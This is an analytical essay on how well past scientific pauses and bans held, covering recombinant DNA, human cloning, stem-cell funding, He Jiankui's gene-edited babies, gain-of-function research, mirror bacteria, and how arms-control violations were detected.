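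Cook-Deegan knows of no violation of the voluntary pause. Berg later wrote that scientists in universities and industry had "universally observed" it, and *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) quotes the phrase with approval. Berg was not a neutral judge, and without inspectors a violation could have escaped notice. Five Soviet scientists joined the consensus at Asilomar, although their government had already begun a secret programme to use gene splicing in weapons. Still, historians have had fifty years to find a violation in the West, which makes an undiscovered one there less likely.

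The pause was easy to keep because it covered only a small part of molecular biology and everyone expected a decision within a year. Few laboratories could do the work, and many of the people running them knew each other. Most American groups depended on the NIH for money. Scientists also had to publish to get credit, so a forbidden experiment was risky and nearly worthless if kept secret. (The UCSF case shows the limits of this, because a paper that names the wrong plasmid doesn't reveal the violation.) Any new germ would also probably have infected the experimenters first.

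Scientists also had little to gain by breaking the pause. The Asilomar statement of 1975 noted that the new techniques had no practical application yet. Two years later, when drug companies were interested in insulin, the UCSF team broke the guidelines within seven months of their publication. The rules had become more formal by then, but the reward for breaking them had grown much faster. Cook-Deegan doubts that scientists would have tolerated a permanent ban as patiently as a brief halt.

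Cook-Deegan counts only one other real violation of the guidelines. In July 1980 Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. He had told both patients that he would not use recombinant DNA. His university's review board rejected the plan the day after he finished. The treatment was very unlikely to help, and it produced no useful evidence. Rumours among other specialists reached the NIH, and the *Los Angeles Times* broke the story in October. Cline resigned as head of department and lost several grants.

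Other scientists obeyed rules they despised, including Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School, who sat on the committee that wrote the guidelines and called the dangers "imaginary". An environmental group discovered that the NIH had no signed safety agreement for his laboratory, and the agency suspended his recombinant DNA grants for five months. Investigators concluded that he had followed the guidelines throughout. His penalty for missing paperwork was heavier than the one the UCSF team received for an actual violation.

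### Was the pause needless?

Thomas turned out to be largely right about the risk. Within a few years, experience had convinced most scientists that the dangers were minimal, and James Watson came to regret signing the letter. Defenders of the pause usually argue that nobody could have known this in 1974. The National Library of Medicine adds that the pause slowed research only briefly, and that common rules then helped it proceed safely and calmed the public.

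This is a good defence of the seven-month pause, which gave scientists time to argue about safety with little loss. It is a weaker defence of the containment rules on human genes, which led researchers to go abroad in 1978, a year after tests had shown how poorly the weakened bacteria survived.

A more cynical criticism is that scientists regulated themselves to keep Congress from doing it. This is at least partly true of 1977, when Harlyn Halvorson, a former president of the American Society for Microbiology, led a vigorous lobbying campaign against legislation, and Fredrickson wanted to keep control flexible and mostly local. It is less convincing as an explanation of the original letter, because Berg's experiment had worried his colleagues three years before it, when legislation was not an issue. Cook-Deegan also thinks an inflexible law would have been a serious mistake. The NIH could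 relax its guidelines when the evidence changed, but changing a law would have required another vote in Congress.

Critics have long objected that the Asilomar organisers confined the discussion to laboratory safety and left out ethics and biological weapons. The organisers of a fiftieth-anniversary meeting there in February 2025 put biological weapons on the programme and invited a wider range of people. Defenders of the original meeting reply that its narrow agenda made it possible for scientists from many countries to agree in four days. They are probably right, but it also meant that the scientists said nothing about the Soviet Union's secret use of gene splicing.

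## Have bans on human cloning and gene-edited babies held?

As far as anyone knows, nobody has produced a cloned child. The ban on gene-edited babies has failed at least once. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited, and he later went to prison. Neither he nor China gained much. Law is only part of the reason so few people have broken these bans. Cloning is still too unreliable to try on people, and editing an embryo would help very few families avoid a disease.

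Scientists clone an animal by moving the nucleus of a body cell, which holds nearly all of the cell's DNA, into an egg whose own nucleus they have removed. If the egg divides, it becomes an embryo with the donor's genes. Reproductive cloning means transferring the embryo to a womb to produce a child. In research cloning, scientists keep the embryo in a dish for about five days, then remove its stem cells, which destroys it. Embryonic stem cells can turn into any kind of cell in the body, so doctors hoped to use them to grow tissue that matched a particular patient.

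### A ban that nearly every government wanted

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult sheep's cell. Dozens of countries have since outlawed human reproductive cloning. Germany and France ban research cloning as well, while Britain and China allow it.

The United Nations failed to agree on a treaty, even though hardly any government wanted to allow cloned children. The United States and its allies would accept only a treaty that banned research cloning as well. In March 2005, after what Associated Press' *U.N. Divided* (2005) calls a four-year struggle, the General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The British delegate, quoted in Scoop's *General Assembly Approves Declaration Banning All Forms Of Cloning*, blamed the "intransigence" of governments that would not let others permit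 research cloning. China also voted against the declaration, although its own rules already forbade cloning a child.

Congress split in the same way. The House of Representatives voted in 2001 and 2003 to outlaw both kinds of cloning, but the Senate never agreed, so the United States still has no federal ban. Some states have their own bans. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says anyone trying to clone a child would need its permission, which it has never given.

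### The people who said they had done it

On 27 December 2002 the company Clonaid announced the birth of a cloned girl named Eve. Its founders belonged to the Raelians, a sect that believes aliens created human beings in laboratories. Clonaid promised independent DNA tests, then said the parents had changed their minds. The test would have been simple because a clone's DNA is almost identical to the donor's. Nobody has seen any evidence that Eve exists, but the announcement brought the Raelians worldwide publicity.

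Severino Antinori, an Italian fertility doctor, said in 2002 that a patient was pregnant with a clone, and in 2009 that he had helped to produce three cloned children. He offered no proof of either claim. His former partner Panayiotis Zavos, who was based in Kentucky, said in 2009 that he had transferred 11 cloned embryos to four women and that none of the women had a lasting pregnancy. If this is true, he was willing to ignore both the law and medical opinion, and failed because the method didn't work.

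The South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-suk, who is often mentioned alongside them, worked on cloning embryos for research, which his country allowed, and was not trying to clone children. In 2004 he reported in *Science* that he had obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo, and in 2005 that he had made 11 sets matched to patients. A former member of his laboratory tipped off a television programme, and anonymous scientists noticed duplicated photographs in his papers. In January 2006 his university concluded that he had fabricated the results. He had used more than 2,000 human eggs, some from his own junior researchers. For almost two years he had received generous state funding and been a national hero, but South Korea had no real lead in cloning. A team in Oregon finally got stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013.

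### Why there is no cloned child

Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 cloning attempts. Monkeys are a better guide to human cloning, and scientists in Shanghai announced in January 2018 that they had cloned two by much the same method.

| Source of the DNA | Embryos transferred | Surrogate mothers | Pregnancies | Births | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells from a monkey fetus | 79 | 21 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
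| Cells from adult monkeys | 181 | 42 | 22 | 2 | 0 |

Copying a living person would require cells from that person, and in the Shanghai experiment both monkeys cloned from adult cells died within hours of birth. The method has since improved. In 2024 a Chinese team described a cloned rhesus monkey that had lived for more than two years, but it was the only survivor from 113 embryos. A clinic with that success rate would need a very large supply of eggs and dozens of women willing to risk miscarriage or the death of a baby.

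There is also little demand for human cloning. Most infertile couples can have a child through IVF or with donated eggs or sperm, and a clone would be a much younger twin of one parent. In a 2001 Gallup poll, almost nine in ten Americans said cloning humans was morally wrong. Some people pay about $50,000 to clone a dog, which is legal and disgusts few people, so some demand for cloned children might well appear if the method became safe and the stigma faded.

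The law can't fully explain the absence of cloned children, because none have appeared in places without a ban either. But the bans and the stigma probably help keep the method unsafe, because skilled laboratories don't attempt it and so nobody learns how to make it work in people. This argument is weakened by the fact that monkey cloning is legal and researchers doing it are solving some of the same problems.

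A clone could also exist in secret, since the child would look like any other and the parents would have good reason to say nothing. This seems unlikely, because the people most eager to clone a human have also sought publicity.

### What a funding limit cost American stem-cell science

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to cells that laboratories had already extracted. The Congressional Research Service's *Stem Cell Research* counts 21 usable cell lines, each a population of cells grown from a single embryo. Scientists could still make new lines with private or state money, so the policy was much weaker than a ban. It also released the first federal grants for embryonic stem cell research. But the previous administration had been about to offer more, and most scientists saw the new rule as a restriction.

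This is one of the few cases in which economists have measured how much a country lost by holding back. For *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), Furman, Murray and Stern took 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells from a list that the National Institutes of Health had drawn up in June 2001. They counted the papers that cited these each year to 2007, separating American papers from foreign ones. They did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. American laboratories had pioneered both subjects in 1998, but Bush's policy covered only stem cells, so if American scientists fell behind in stem cells but not in RNA interference, the policy was the likely cause.

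| Year | American stem-cell papers, compared with the expected level |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% lower |
| 2002 | 57% lower |
| 2003 | 60% lower |
| 2004 | 33% lower |
| 2005 | 26% lower |
| 2006 | 34% lower |
| 2007 | 21% lower (could be chance) |

The recovery began before most state money arrived. Rich universities found private donors. Harvard opened a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million for it by 2006. It kept this work physically separate from anything that used federal funds. Over the whole period, output fell by about a third at the 25 leading American universities and by 46% elsewhere. Some Americans worked with foreign colleagues who faced fewer restrictions, and these joint papers fell behind only in 2001.

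The policy may not explain the whole shortfall. A paper usually takes six months to a year to appear, so a policy announced in August 2001 can't explain that year's shortfall. Furman and colleagues attribute it to uncertainty after the presidential election, when the new administration put grant applications on hold. They also compared research on human embryonic stem cells with other stem-cell research, which reduced the shortfall to 36% in 2002–03 and removed it entirely after that. They distrust this comparison because scientists could switch between the two subjects. But if Americans had switched to other stem cells, the comparison should have made the shortfall look larger. Either the policy discouraged American stem-cell research in general, or the United States was falling behind for some other reason.

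Foreign scientists did publish more. Israel produced 43 papers citing the 16 up to 2001, and 348 in the following six years. Between the same periods, Japan's count rose from 45 to 330 and England's from 122 to 461, while America's rose from 442 to 1,604. China, South Korea and Singapore became significant contributors. The data can't show how much of this was due to American policy, because other countries were spending more on science anyway.

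In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) counted all 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published from 1999 to 2010 and found no significant overall loss to the United States.

| Share of the world's papers | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells (1999–2010) | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
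| Countries with flexible rules | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Countries with tight restrictions | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The two studies' findings conflict less than their conclusions do. In both, American scientists lagged in the early 2000s and then caught up. Only 42 of the 1,847 papers appeared in the first five years, so a large American shortfall then hardly affects the total. By 2007 the states were providing $250 million a year, and researchers in California alone produced 30% of the American papers.

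Countries with tight restrictions seem to have lost much more than the United States did. Germany, for example, produced 4% of the papers on human embryonic stem cells but 8% of those on other stem cells. Some of that gap may reflect a lack of interest, since countries where the research was unpopular were also more likely to restrict it.

The countries with flexible rules gained only a temporary advantage. President Obama lifted the funding limit in 2009, and an American company began the first clinical trial of a treatment made from embryonic stem cells in 2010. But in 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto had already turned ordinary mouse cells into cells that behave much like embryonic ones, and in 2007 his team and one in Wisconsin did the same with human cells. Their methods needed no embryos or eggs, which removed most of the reason for research cloning. Japan, which Vakili and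 colleagues class among the restricted countries, had made the most valuable discovery in the field.

### He Jiankui's twins

He Jiankui taught at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. He recruited couples in which the man had HIV, fertilised the women's eggs in a laboratory, and used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to disable the gene CCR5. Most strains of HIV need the protein this gene makes to enter human cells. Two women became pregnant. The first gave birth to twin girls in 2018, and the second had a baby in 2019.

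Health ministry guidelines from 2003 forbade starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo but carried no criminal penalty. Scientists at an international summit in 2015 also said that doing so would be irresponsible until it was safe and had broad public support.

The story came out on 25 November 2018, after a journalist found He Jiankui's entry in a public register of clinical trials. He had prepared videos announcing the births, and he presented his data at a summit in Hong Kong three days later. He evidently expected praise, but more than 100 Chinese scientists signed a statement condemning him, as *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* recounts. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and at least one had heard about a pregnancy that April, but none of them had made it public, and the twins were born before the story came out.

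In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, then about $430,000. The charge was practising medicine without a licence, because China had no law specifically against what he had done. Two colleagues received shorter sentences, one of them suspended. All three pleaded guilty, according to *Human genome editing*, a paper on how to prevent rogue experiments.

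He Jiankui's edits had almost no medical benefit. Clinics could already prevent a father with HIV from infecting his child by washing his sperm. About a tenth of people of European descent carry one copy of a natural CCR5 mutation that gives some protection against HIV, but *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection* explains that He Jiankui made other changes to the gene. Their effects in people are unknown, and some strains of HIV don't need CCR5. In *Gene-edited babies* (2019), Wang and Yang, two gene-editing researchers in China, found "a troubling lack" of both basic medical ethics and the necessary understanding of genetics.

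He Jiankui had no technical lead. Other laboratories had been editing human embryos since 2015 and could have attempted a pregnancy, but chose not to. The experiment brought him fame and a criminal record, but no published scientific paper on the babies. He left prison in 2022. *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025) summarises a 2025 talk in which Stanford's Hank Greely said that He was editing genes again without support from the Chinese government.

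China appears to have gained nothing it wanted from He Jiankui's experiment. In 2021 it made implanting an edited or cloned human embryo a crime, with up to seven years in prison for the worst cases. He's punishment may also have had some deterrent effect abroad. A journalist's article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society in 2026 describes scientists who privately favour editing embryos but are too timid to say so, and are "no doubt mindful" of what happened to him.

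He Jiankui arguably did gain something, because he turned a hypothetical question into a practical one. People now discuss when to allow edited babies as well as whether to. But the recent revival of interest comes more from better editing tools and private money than from his results.

### Would another moratorium help?

In March 2019 specialists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on creating genetically modified children until certain conditions were met. BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline* reports that the director of the National Institutes of Health strongly backed the call. Paul Berg, who had led the call for the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA, signed it, but David Baltimore, who had also signed the 1974 letter, thought a moratorium would be too rigid. Governments did not adopt a moratorium.

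In May 2025, three organisations representing the gene and cell therapy industry and its scientists made a similar call, this time for ten years (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). They repeated it that November in response to companies that wanted to go ahead. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) gives three main reasons, which are lack of medical need, safety and ethics. The companies behind this call treat patients who are already alive, so they also have a commercial reason to avoid a scandal over babies, though that doesn't make their arguments wrong.

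There is fairly strong evidence that most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can avoid doing so by using IVF and choosing an unaffected embryo. Editing would help couples whose embryos would all inherit the disease. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) cites an estimate, based on 19 disorders, that such couples account for fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States. There may be 200 such couples in India affected by one blood disorder, and possibly thousands in sub-Saharan Africa affected by sickle cell disease.

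Safety is harder to judge because the tools are improving quickly. The original form of CRISPR cuts both strands of the DNA, and the cell sometimes repairs the cut badly or loses a whole chromosome. Newer versions avoid a full break. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University used one of them on single-cell human embryos in June 2026. The chemist Alexis Komor said this might have broken a "gentleman's agreement", but the restraint most scientists had accepted was on starting pregnancies, which Egli's team did not do.

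Better tools have not solved mosaicism, in which an edit is present in some of an embryo's cells but not others. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so an embryo can pass the test and still carry errors in its other cells.

### Ways round the American rule

Since late 2015 Congress has used the federal budget to bar the FDA from considering any application to start a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo. The ban blocks lawful trials, but Congress has to renew it every year. NPR (2025) reported that some observers thought the ban might change under the Trump administration, which favours deregulation and IVF.

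An American doctor got round the rule by going abroad. In 2016 John Zhang, who runs a fertility clinic in New York, announced the birth of a boy conceived using healthy mitochondria, the parts of a cell that produce energy, from a second woman's egg. Mitochondria carry a little DNA of their own, so the FDA treats this as genetic modification. Zhang made the embryo in New York and transferred it to the mother in Mexico. The FDA's only visible response was to write to him in 2017, telling him to stop marketing the technique. The family may have avoided a fatal disease, which would be a larger benefit than He Jiankui's patients got. Britain legalised a similar treatment in 2015, and in 2025 doctors there reported eight births, so the American rule has probably harmed a small number of families.

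Several start-ups now want to edit embryos, including Origin Genomics, Preventive and Bootstrap Bio. Cathy Tie, He Jiankui's former wife, launched Origin Genomics immediately after Manhattan Genomics, which she co-founded, closed in March 2026. Origin promises to work only in the United States and under independent ethical review. The Center for Genetics and Society, which opposes such work, says in *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* that Tie hopes to get past the federal rule with state "Right to Try" laws, which let some patients use unapproved treatments. As of September, Origin was still testing its technology in cells, according to Stein's (2026) *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*.

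Patent licences may slow companies that want to make gene-edited babies. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts licenses some of the most precise editing tools, and Undark reports that its written licences forbid using them to modify human embryos for reproduction or any other heritable purpose. A patent holder can sue a company that breaks this term, which may be a more immediate threat than a moratorium without penalties. But patents expire, and they are of little use in countries where the holder has none.

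With so few medical cases, a company that broke the ban would probably make most of its money from parents who want taller, healthier or cleverer children. Max Berry, a biotechnology entrepreneur, told a meeting in California in 2025 that editing embryos made sense "only for enhancement". Experts doubt that editing could raise intelligence much, because many genes affect it, each very slightly. A company could still sell the service before anyone had shown that it worked, since parents would have to wait years to find out.

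## What did the pauses on gain-of-function research stop?

Since 2012, scientists and the US government have stopped several dozen projects that might have made a virus or bacterium more dangerous. Most of the restrictions applied only to research the US government funded, and officials later exempted about half of the projects in the best-known pause. No laboratory or country that continued such research has gained an obvious lead, though nobody was monitoring them closely.

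Taken literally, gain-of-function research is any work that gives an organism a new or stronger property, such as Genentech's alteration of bacteria to make human insulin. The public argument is about a much smaller group of experiments, in which scientists make a germ deadlier or more contagious to find out whether the same changes might occur naturally. They hope to recognise a dangerous strain early and have drugs and vaccines ready. Critics fear that the altered germ could infect a laboratory worker and start a pandemic.

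A rule that covers only this smaller group is hard to write. A list of named viruses misses anything new. A rule based on an experiment's results requires scientists to predict them, and some objected that if they could do that, they wouldn't need the experiment. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, replies that any safety rule has to rely on forecasts, because people must decide whether to start an experiment before they know its results. A rule based on a scientist's purpose would also work poorly, because vaccine research can produce a more dangerous virus.

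| Restraint | What it covered | Effect on projects | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists' own pause, 2012–13 | experiments that might make H5N1 bird flu spread between mammals | number unknown | planned for 60 days, lasted a year |
| US funding pause, 2014–17 | influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | 21 paused, 10 of them later exempted | planned for 12 months, lasted 38 |
| US health department reviews, 2017–25 | enhanced germs that could cause a pandemic | 4 reviewed: 2 approved, 1 approved in part, 1 refused | about seven years |
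| US suspension since May 2025 | "dangerous" gain-of-function research on any germ | 40 suspended | still in force in September 2026 |

### A pause after the ferret experiments

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people with confirmed infections, but it did not spread from person to person. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, reported that they had altered the virus to spread through the air between ferrets, which often stand in for people in flu research. An American advisory board asked the journals to leave out details that could help someone misuse the work. In March 2012 the board supported publishing revised versions of both papers, unanimously for one and by 12 votes to 6 for the other.

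That January, 39 flu researchers, including the leaders of both teams, had agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days while the public debated them. They extended the pause until January 2013. Their statement named a type of experiment rather than particular projects, so it is hard to say how many projects stopped.

The two teams kept their lead during the pause because they had already finished the disputed work, which they published in 2012. Anyone hoping to catch up had to wait. Unlike the flu researchers, the biologists of 1974 had paused largely before anyone did the most worrying experiments.

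In February 2013 the US health department set seven conditions for funding this kind of H5N1 research. The first, which Epstein considers the most important, was that the new virus had to be one that could evolve naturally. Creating a virus that would never arise outside a laboratory adds a risk without preparing anyone for a real outbreak.

### Twenty-one projects and a three-year wait

In 2014, staff at American government laboratories shipped live anthrax that they thought was dead, contaminated a mild flu sample with H5N1, and found forgotten vials of smallpox. None of these accidents involved an enhanced virus, but they made promises of safe handling harder to believe. One group of scientists called for limits on creating potential pandemic germs pending a proper risk assessment. A rival group, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that such research was safe and essential.

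On 17 October the White House paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more contagious through the air. It asked privately funded scientists to stop voluntarily. According to the U.S. Government (2014), federally funded research under contract had stopped, but scientists with existing federal grants were also pausing by choice.

Some researchers said the pause had halted important public-health work. KBIA's *Scientists Fight For Superbug Research As U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014) reports that Kanta Subbarao, a government virologist, wanted to develop a mouse model for testing MERS drugs during an outbreak of the disease. Stacey Schultz-Cherry, a flu researcher in Memphis, said her stop-work order even covered monitoring flu viruses that were already circulating.

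Officials soon allowed both kinds of work. The November answers said that flu monitoring should continue unless scientists were making the viruses more dangerous. Stanley Perlman of the University of Iowa had an exemption for a MERS mouse model by January 2015, according to BuzzFeed News' *The US Government Just Lifted A Ban On Making Deadly Viruses*. Both delays seem to have lasted weeks or months.

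Bird flu researchers waited much longer. Paul Duprex, a Boston virologist who opposed the pause, had at least been glad that the process was "not open-ended", but it lasted more than three times as long as planned. The government's advisers delivered their recommendations in May 2016, and officials took another 19 months to turn them into a working policy.

Kawaoka warned that repeated pauses would slow improvements in vaccines and antiviral drugs. His warning is hard to test, because nobody can observe the discoveries a pause prevented. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reports that his own team continued related experiments that did not use live virus. That presumably limited any loss. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* quotes Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist who supported the pause,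 as saying that the controversial experiments had "done almost nothing to improve our preparedness for pandemic". At least two of the frozen projects went to the health department for review in 2018, and Epstein reports that it approved them with changes meant to lower the risks and raise the benefits.

### Four reviews in seven years

From December 2017, the health department reviewed proposals likely to create a germ that was highly contagious and highly virulent in people. (Other departments never set up a review, so for them the 2014 pause formally continued.) Scientists had to show that no safer method could answer their question. Lipsitch objected that they would always pass this test, because only a dangerous experiment can show whether a particular strain could evolve to spread between ferrets. The reviews exempted vaccine development and the monitoring of natural viruses. Tom Inglesby,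 a health security specialist at Johns Hopkins University, pointed out that a new strain is just as dangerous when it is made for a good purpose.

By early 2025 the department had reviewed only four projects, which surprised people who had helped write the policy. Epstein compares this with a survey of biosafety professionals, in which 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create such germs. Several respondents may have worked at the same place, and some may have misunderstood the definition. Unless that explains the gap, most of the research was escaping review.

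The NIH itself decided which of its grants to send for review. Its most disputed decision concerned EcoHealth Alliance, a New York research group that shared a grant with the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. Scientists in Wuhan made hybrids of bat coronaviruses and tested them in mice. The NIH ruled that this work fell outside the pause, and later outside the reviews, but told the researchers to stop and report if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the original virus. The agency's grant managers had flagged some of EcoHealth's proposed experiments for an internal committee, according to *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, an article by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know. The managers and the committee then decided that the pause did not cover those experiments.

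In 2021 the NIH said EcoHealth had failed to promptly report that a hybrid virus made mice sicker than expected. EcoHealth disputed this, and in 2025 the government barred it from federal funding for five years. Whoever was right, the safeguard relied on a grant-holder to report results that could end its own project.

Senator Rand Paul and Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH's infectious disease institute, had a shouting match in July 2021 over whether the Wuhan work was gain-of-function research. Paul insisted that it was and Fauci that it wasn't, but Epstein shows that they were using different definitions. Paul meant any work that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci meant work that required the department's special review.

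The origin of COVID-19 is still disputed. Many virologists think the virus passed from animals to people at a market in Wuhan, while others suspect it came from the institute. In mid-2025, Epstein found no definitive evidence either way. The NIH says the viruses in the project it funded were too genetically different to have caused the pandemic.

The American rules could be inadequate even if the virus were proved to have a natural origin, because another experiment could still go wrong. Proof of a laboratory origin would not necessarily show that the rules had failed, because the virus might have been an unaltered sample from a bat, which they never covered, or it might have come from work that China paid for.

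### From review to prohibition

A broader review policy, without the exemptions for vaccines and monitoring, was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and to suspend "dangerous" gain-of-function research in the meantime (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, 2025). The deadline passed without a new policy, and Reason (2025) reported signs that the NIH was still funding risky virology. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out that July, more than ten months late.

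The 2026 policy prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research instead of just requiring a review. It applies to any germ or toxin and lists seven forbidden outcomes, including making a germ more harmful, more contagious or harder to treat, and recreating an extinct one. An experiment falls under the ban if it has a substantial risk of such an outcome and could seriously harm society. If the risk is less clear, a single review board examines the proposal. This partly addresses the complaint that funders police themselves, although the funding agencies set up the board. Researchers must also declare whether each proposal is risky, and the board may audit up to a quarter of the negative declarations each year. If one is false, the institution can lose federal funding for the life sciences for up to five years.

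The ban is less absolute than it looks, because a footnote says that officials should weigh an experiment's medical benefits against its dangers. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the vague wording will complicate the rules. One of them, Lipsitch, thinks the policy could be too loose or too strict in practice, according to an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026). In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology predicts that the policy will make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

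The suspended projects give the critics some support. About half of the 40 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and which doctors can usually treat. A strain that resisted every drug would be serious, but tuberculosis is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. The projects stay suspended until agencies have written detailed guidance and set up the review board, and the policy gave the agencies until January 2027 to finish the guidance. Some scientists could therefore wait more than a year and a half.

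### Did the work go elsewhere?

The American rules could not stop work that other governments or private donors paid for, and extending them to privately funded work would probably require action by Congress. In 2022 scientists at Boston University made a hybrid coronavirus without asking the NIH to review the experiment first. The university said it had paid for the experiment itself, though NIH grants had helped develop the tools. Foreign laboratories also had the skills to do such research. A team in Harbin, China, published a study of hybrid bird flu viruses in May 2013, a few months after the scientists' pause ended.

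Neither example shows that a pause drove work elsewhere, and Fouchier's experience suggests that moving was not always easy. He worked in the Netherlands, outside the reach of American law, but his laboratory depended on American grants, so the pause still affected it. His bird flu proposals, approved before the pause began in 2014, were put on hold, and in December 2017 he was hoping to resubmit them.

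The 2026 policy may produce better figures because it requires institutions with federal life-science grants to report any risky work funded by other sources. The figures will still leave out companies without federal money and most foreign laboratories.

A rival that had gained a scientific lead would probably have published the results, since scientists want credit. A medical lead would be a vaccine or drug that paused laboratories could not match. Subbarao and Kawaoka warned of delays to everyone's work, but did not claim that foreign competitors had got ahead. A military lead is harder to rule out, because a secret programme like the Soviet Union's would not appear in grant records. But a highly contagious virus would be a poor weapon for most armies, since it could easily infect their own side.

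### Stopping mirror bacteria before they exist

Many molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. Life on Earth uses only one form of the molecules that make up its proteins and genes. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to stop it, leading to widespread and deadly infections.

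Nobody can make a mirror cell yet. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) suggests that it might become possible in 10 to 30 years. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026), the synthetic biologist John Glass says "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea, but the article adds that preventing it is harder than it sounds. One difficulty is that single mirror molecules could lead to better medicines, and learning to build them may also bring scientists closer to making a mirror cell.

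The 2026 American policy bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Epstein pointed out that the 2024 version would not have applied to them, because it did not cover a germ built from scratch. According to Huxiu, no government had passed a law against mirror-life research by September 2026, and scientists disagreed about whether to ban it so soon.

Restraint is easier early on, when researchers have less to give up. The flu researchers had already committed grants and careers to their experiments when they paused, but nobody has yet made a mirror bacterium. Anyone who tried to make one in secret would probably need many years, which would give others more time to notice. They would also gain little, because they would have no obvious protection against it. But the consensus against making one is untested, since nobody can break it yet. It will be harder to keep if a laboratory with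 good medical reasons for its work comes within a few steps of a living mirror cell.

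## Which kinds of checking caught violators in time?

In the most serious cases, other countries were usually better at detecting violations than at stopping them. They learned of German rearmament, the Krasnoyarsk radar, North Korea's plutonium and Russia's banned cruise missile years before any of them could affect a war, but permanently stopped only the radar. The big exception is the Soviet germ-weapons programme, whose existence outsiders could not prove for 17 years.

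### How fourteen violations came to light

The dates of discovery below are for firm evidence, which often came long after the first suspicions. Some starting dates are approximate.

| Violation | Began | How others found out | When others acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany's secret rearmament | about 1920 | inspectors, early 1920s; press leak, 1926 | not before 1939 |
| Italy's overweight cruisers | 1929 | repairs in a British dockyard, 1936 | never |
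| Soviet preparations for nuclear tests | early 1961 | open announcement, August 1961 | American tests, September 1961 |
| Soviet germ weapons | 1972 | insider source, October 1989 | private demands, spring 1990 |
| California's uncertified plasmid | January 1977 | journalist, September 1977 | Senate questions, November 1977 |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | about 1979 | satellite, 1983 | protests from 1983, success in 1989 |
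| Iraq's gas attacks on Iran | 1983 | UN specialists, March 1984 | condemnation only |
| North Korea's plutonium | by 1990 | inspectors' samples, 1992 | freeze, 1994 |
| Iraq's hidden germ-weapons programme | 1991 | inspectors, July 1995; insider source, August 1995 | main factory destroyed, 1996 |
| North Korea's uranium enrichment | late 1990s | American intelligence, 2002 | oil shipments stopped, 2002 |
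| Russia's 9M729 missile | tests from 2008 | American intelligence, soon after 2008 | American withdrawal, 2019 |
| Illegal production of the gas CFC-11 | about 2012 | air sampling, 2018 | crackdown, 2018–19 |
| Syria's undeclared chemical weapons | 2013 | sarin attack, April 2017 | American air strike, April 2017 |
| He Jiankui's edited embryos | 2018 | public register of trials, November 2018 | prison sentence, December 2019 |

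Inspectors or UN specialists were the first to establish four of the fourteen violations. Satellites, other intelligence or air sampling revealed another four, and an insider or a journalist revealed three. In the remaining three, the violators gave themselves away by announcing the tests, using the gas, or sending a damaged cruiser to Gibraltar. About half of the violations went undetected for four years or more, and any that were never detected can't be counted here.

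Satellites are good for spotting large objects that take years to build, although American analysts missed the Krasnoyarsk radar for about four years. Inspectors do best when forbidden work leaves a physical trace. For example, plutonium slowly produces americium, so the ratio of the two shows roughly when someone separated the plutonium. Inspectors used this ratio to tell that North Korea had separated plutonium several times.

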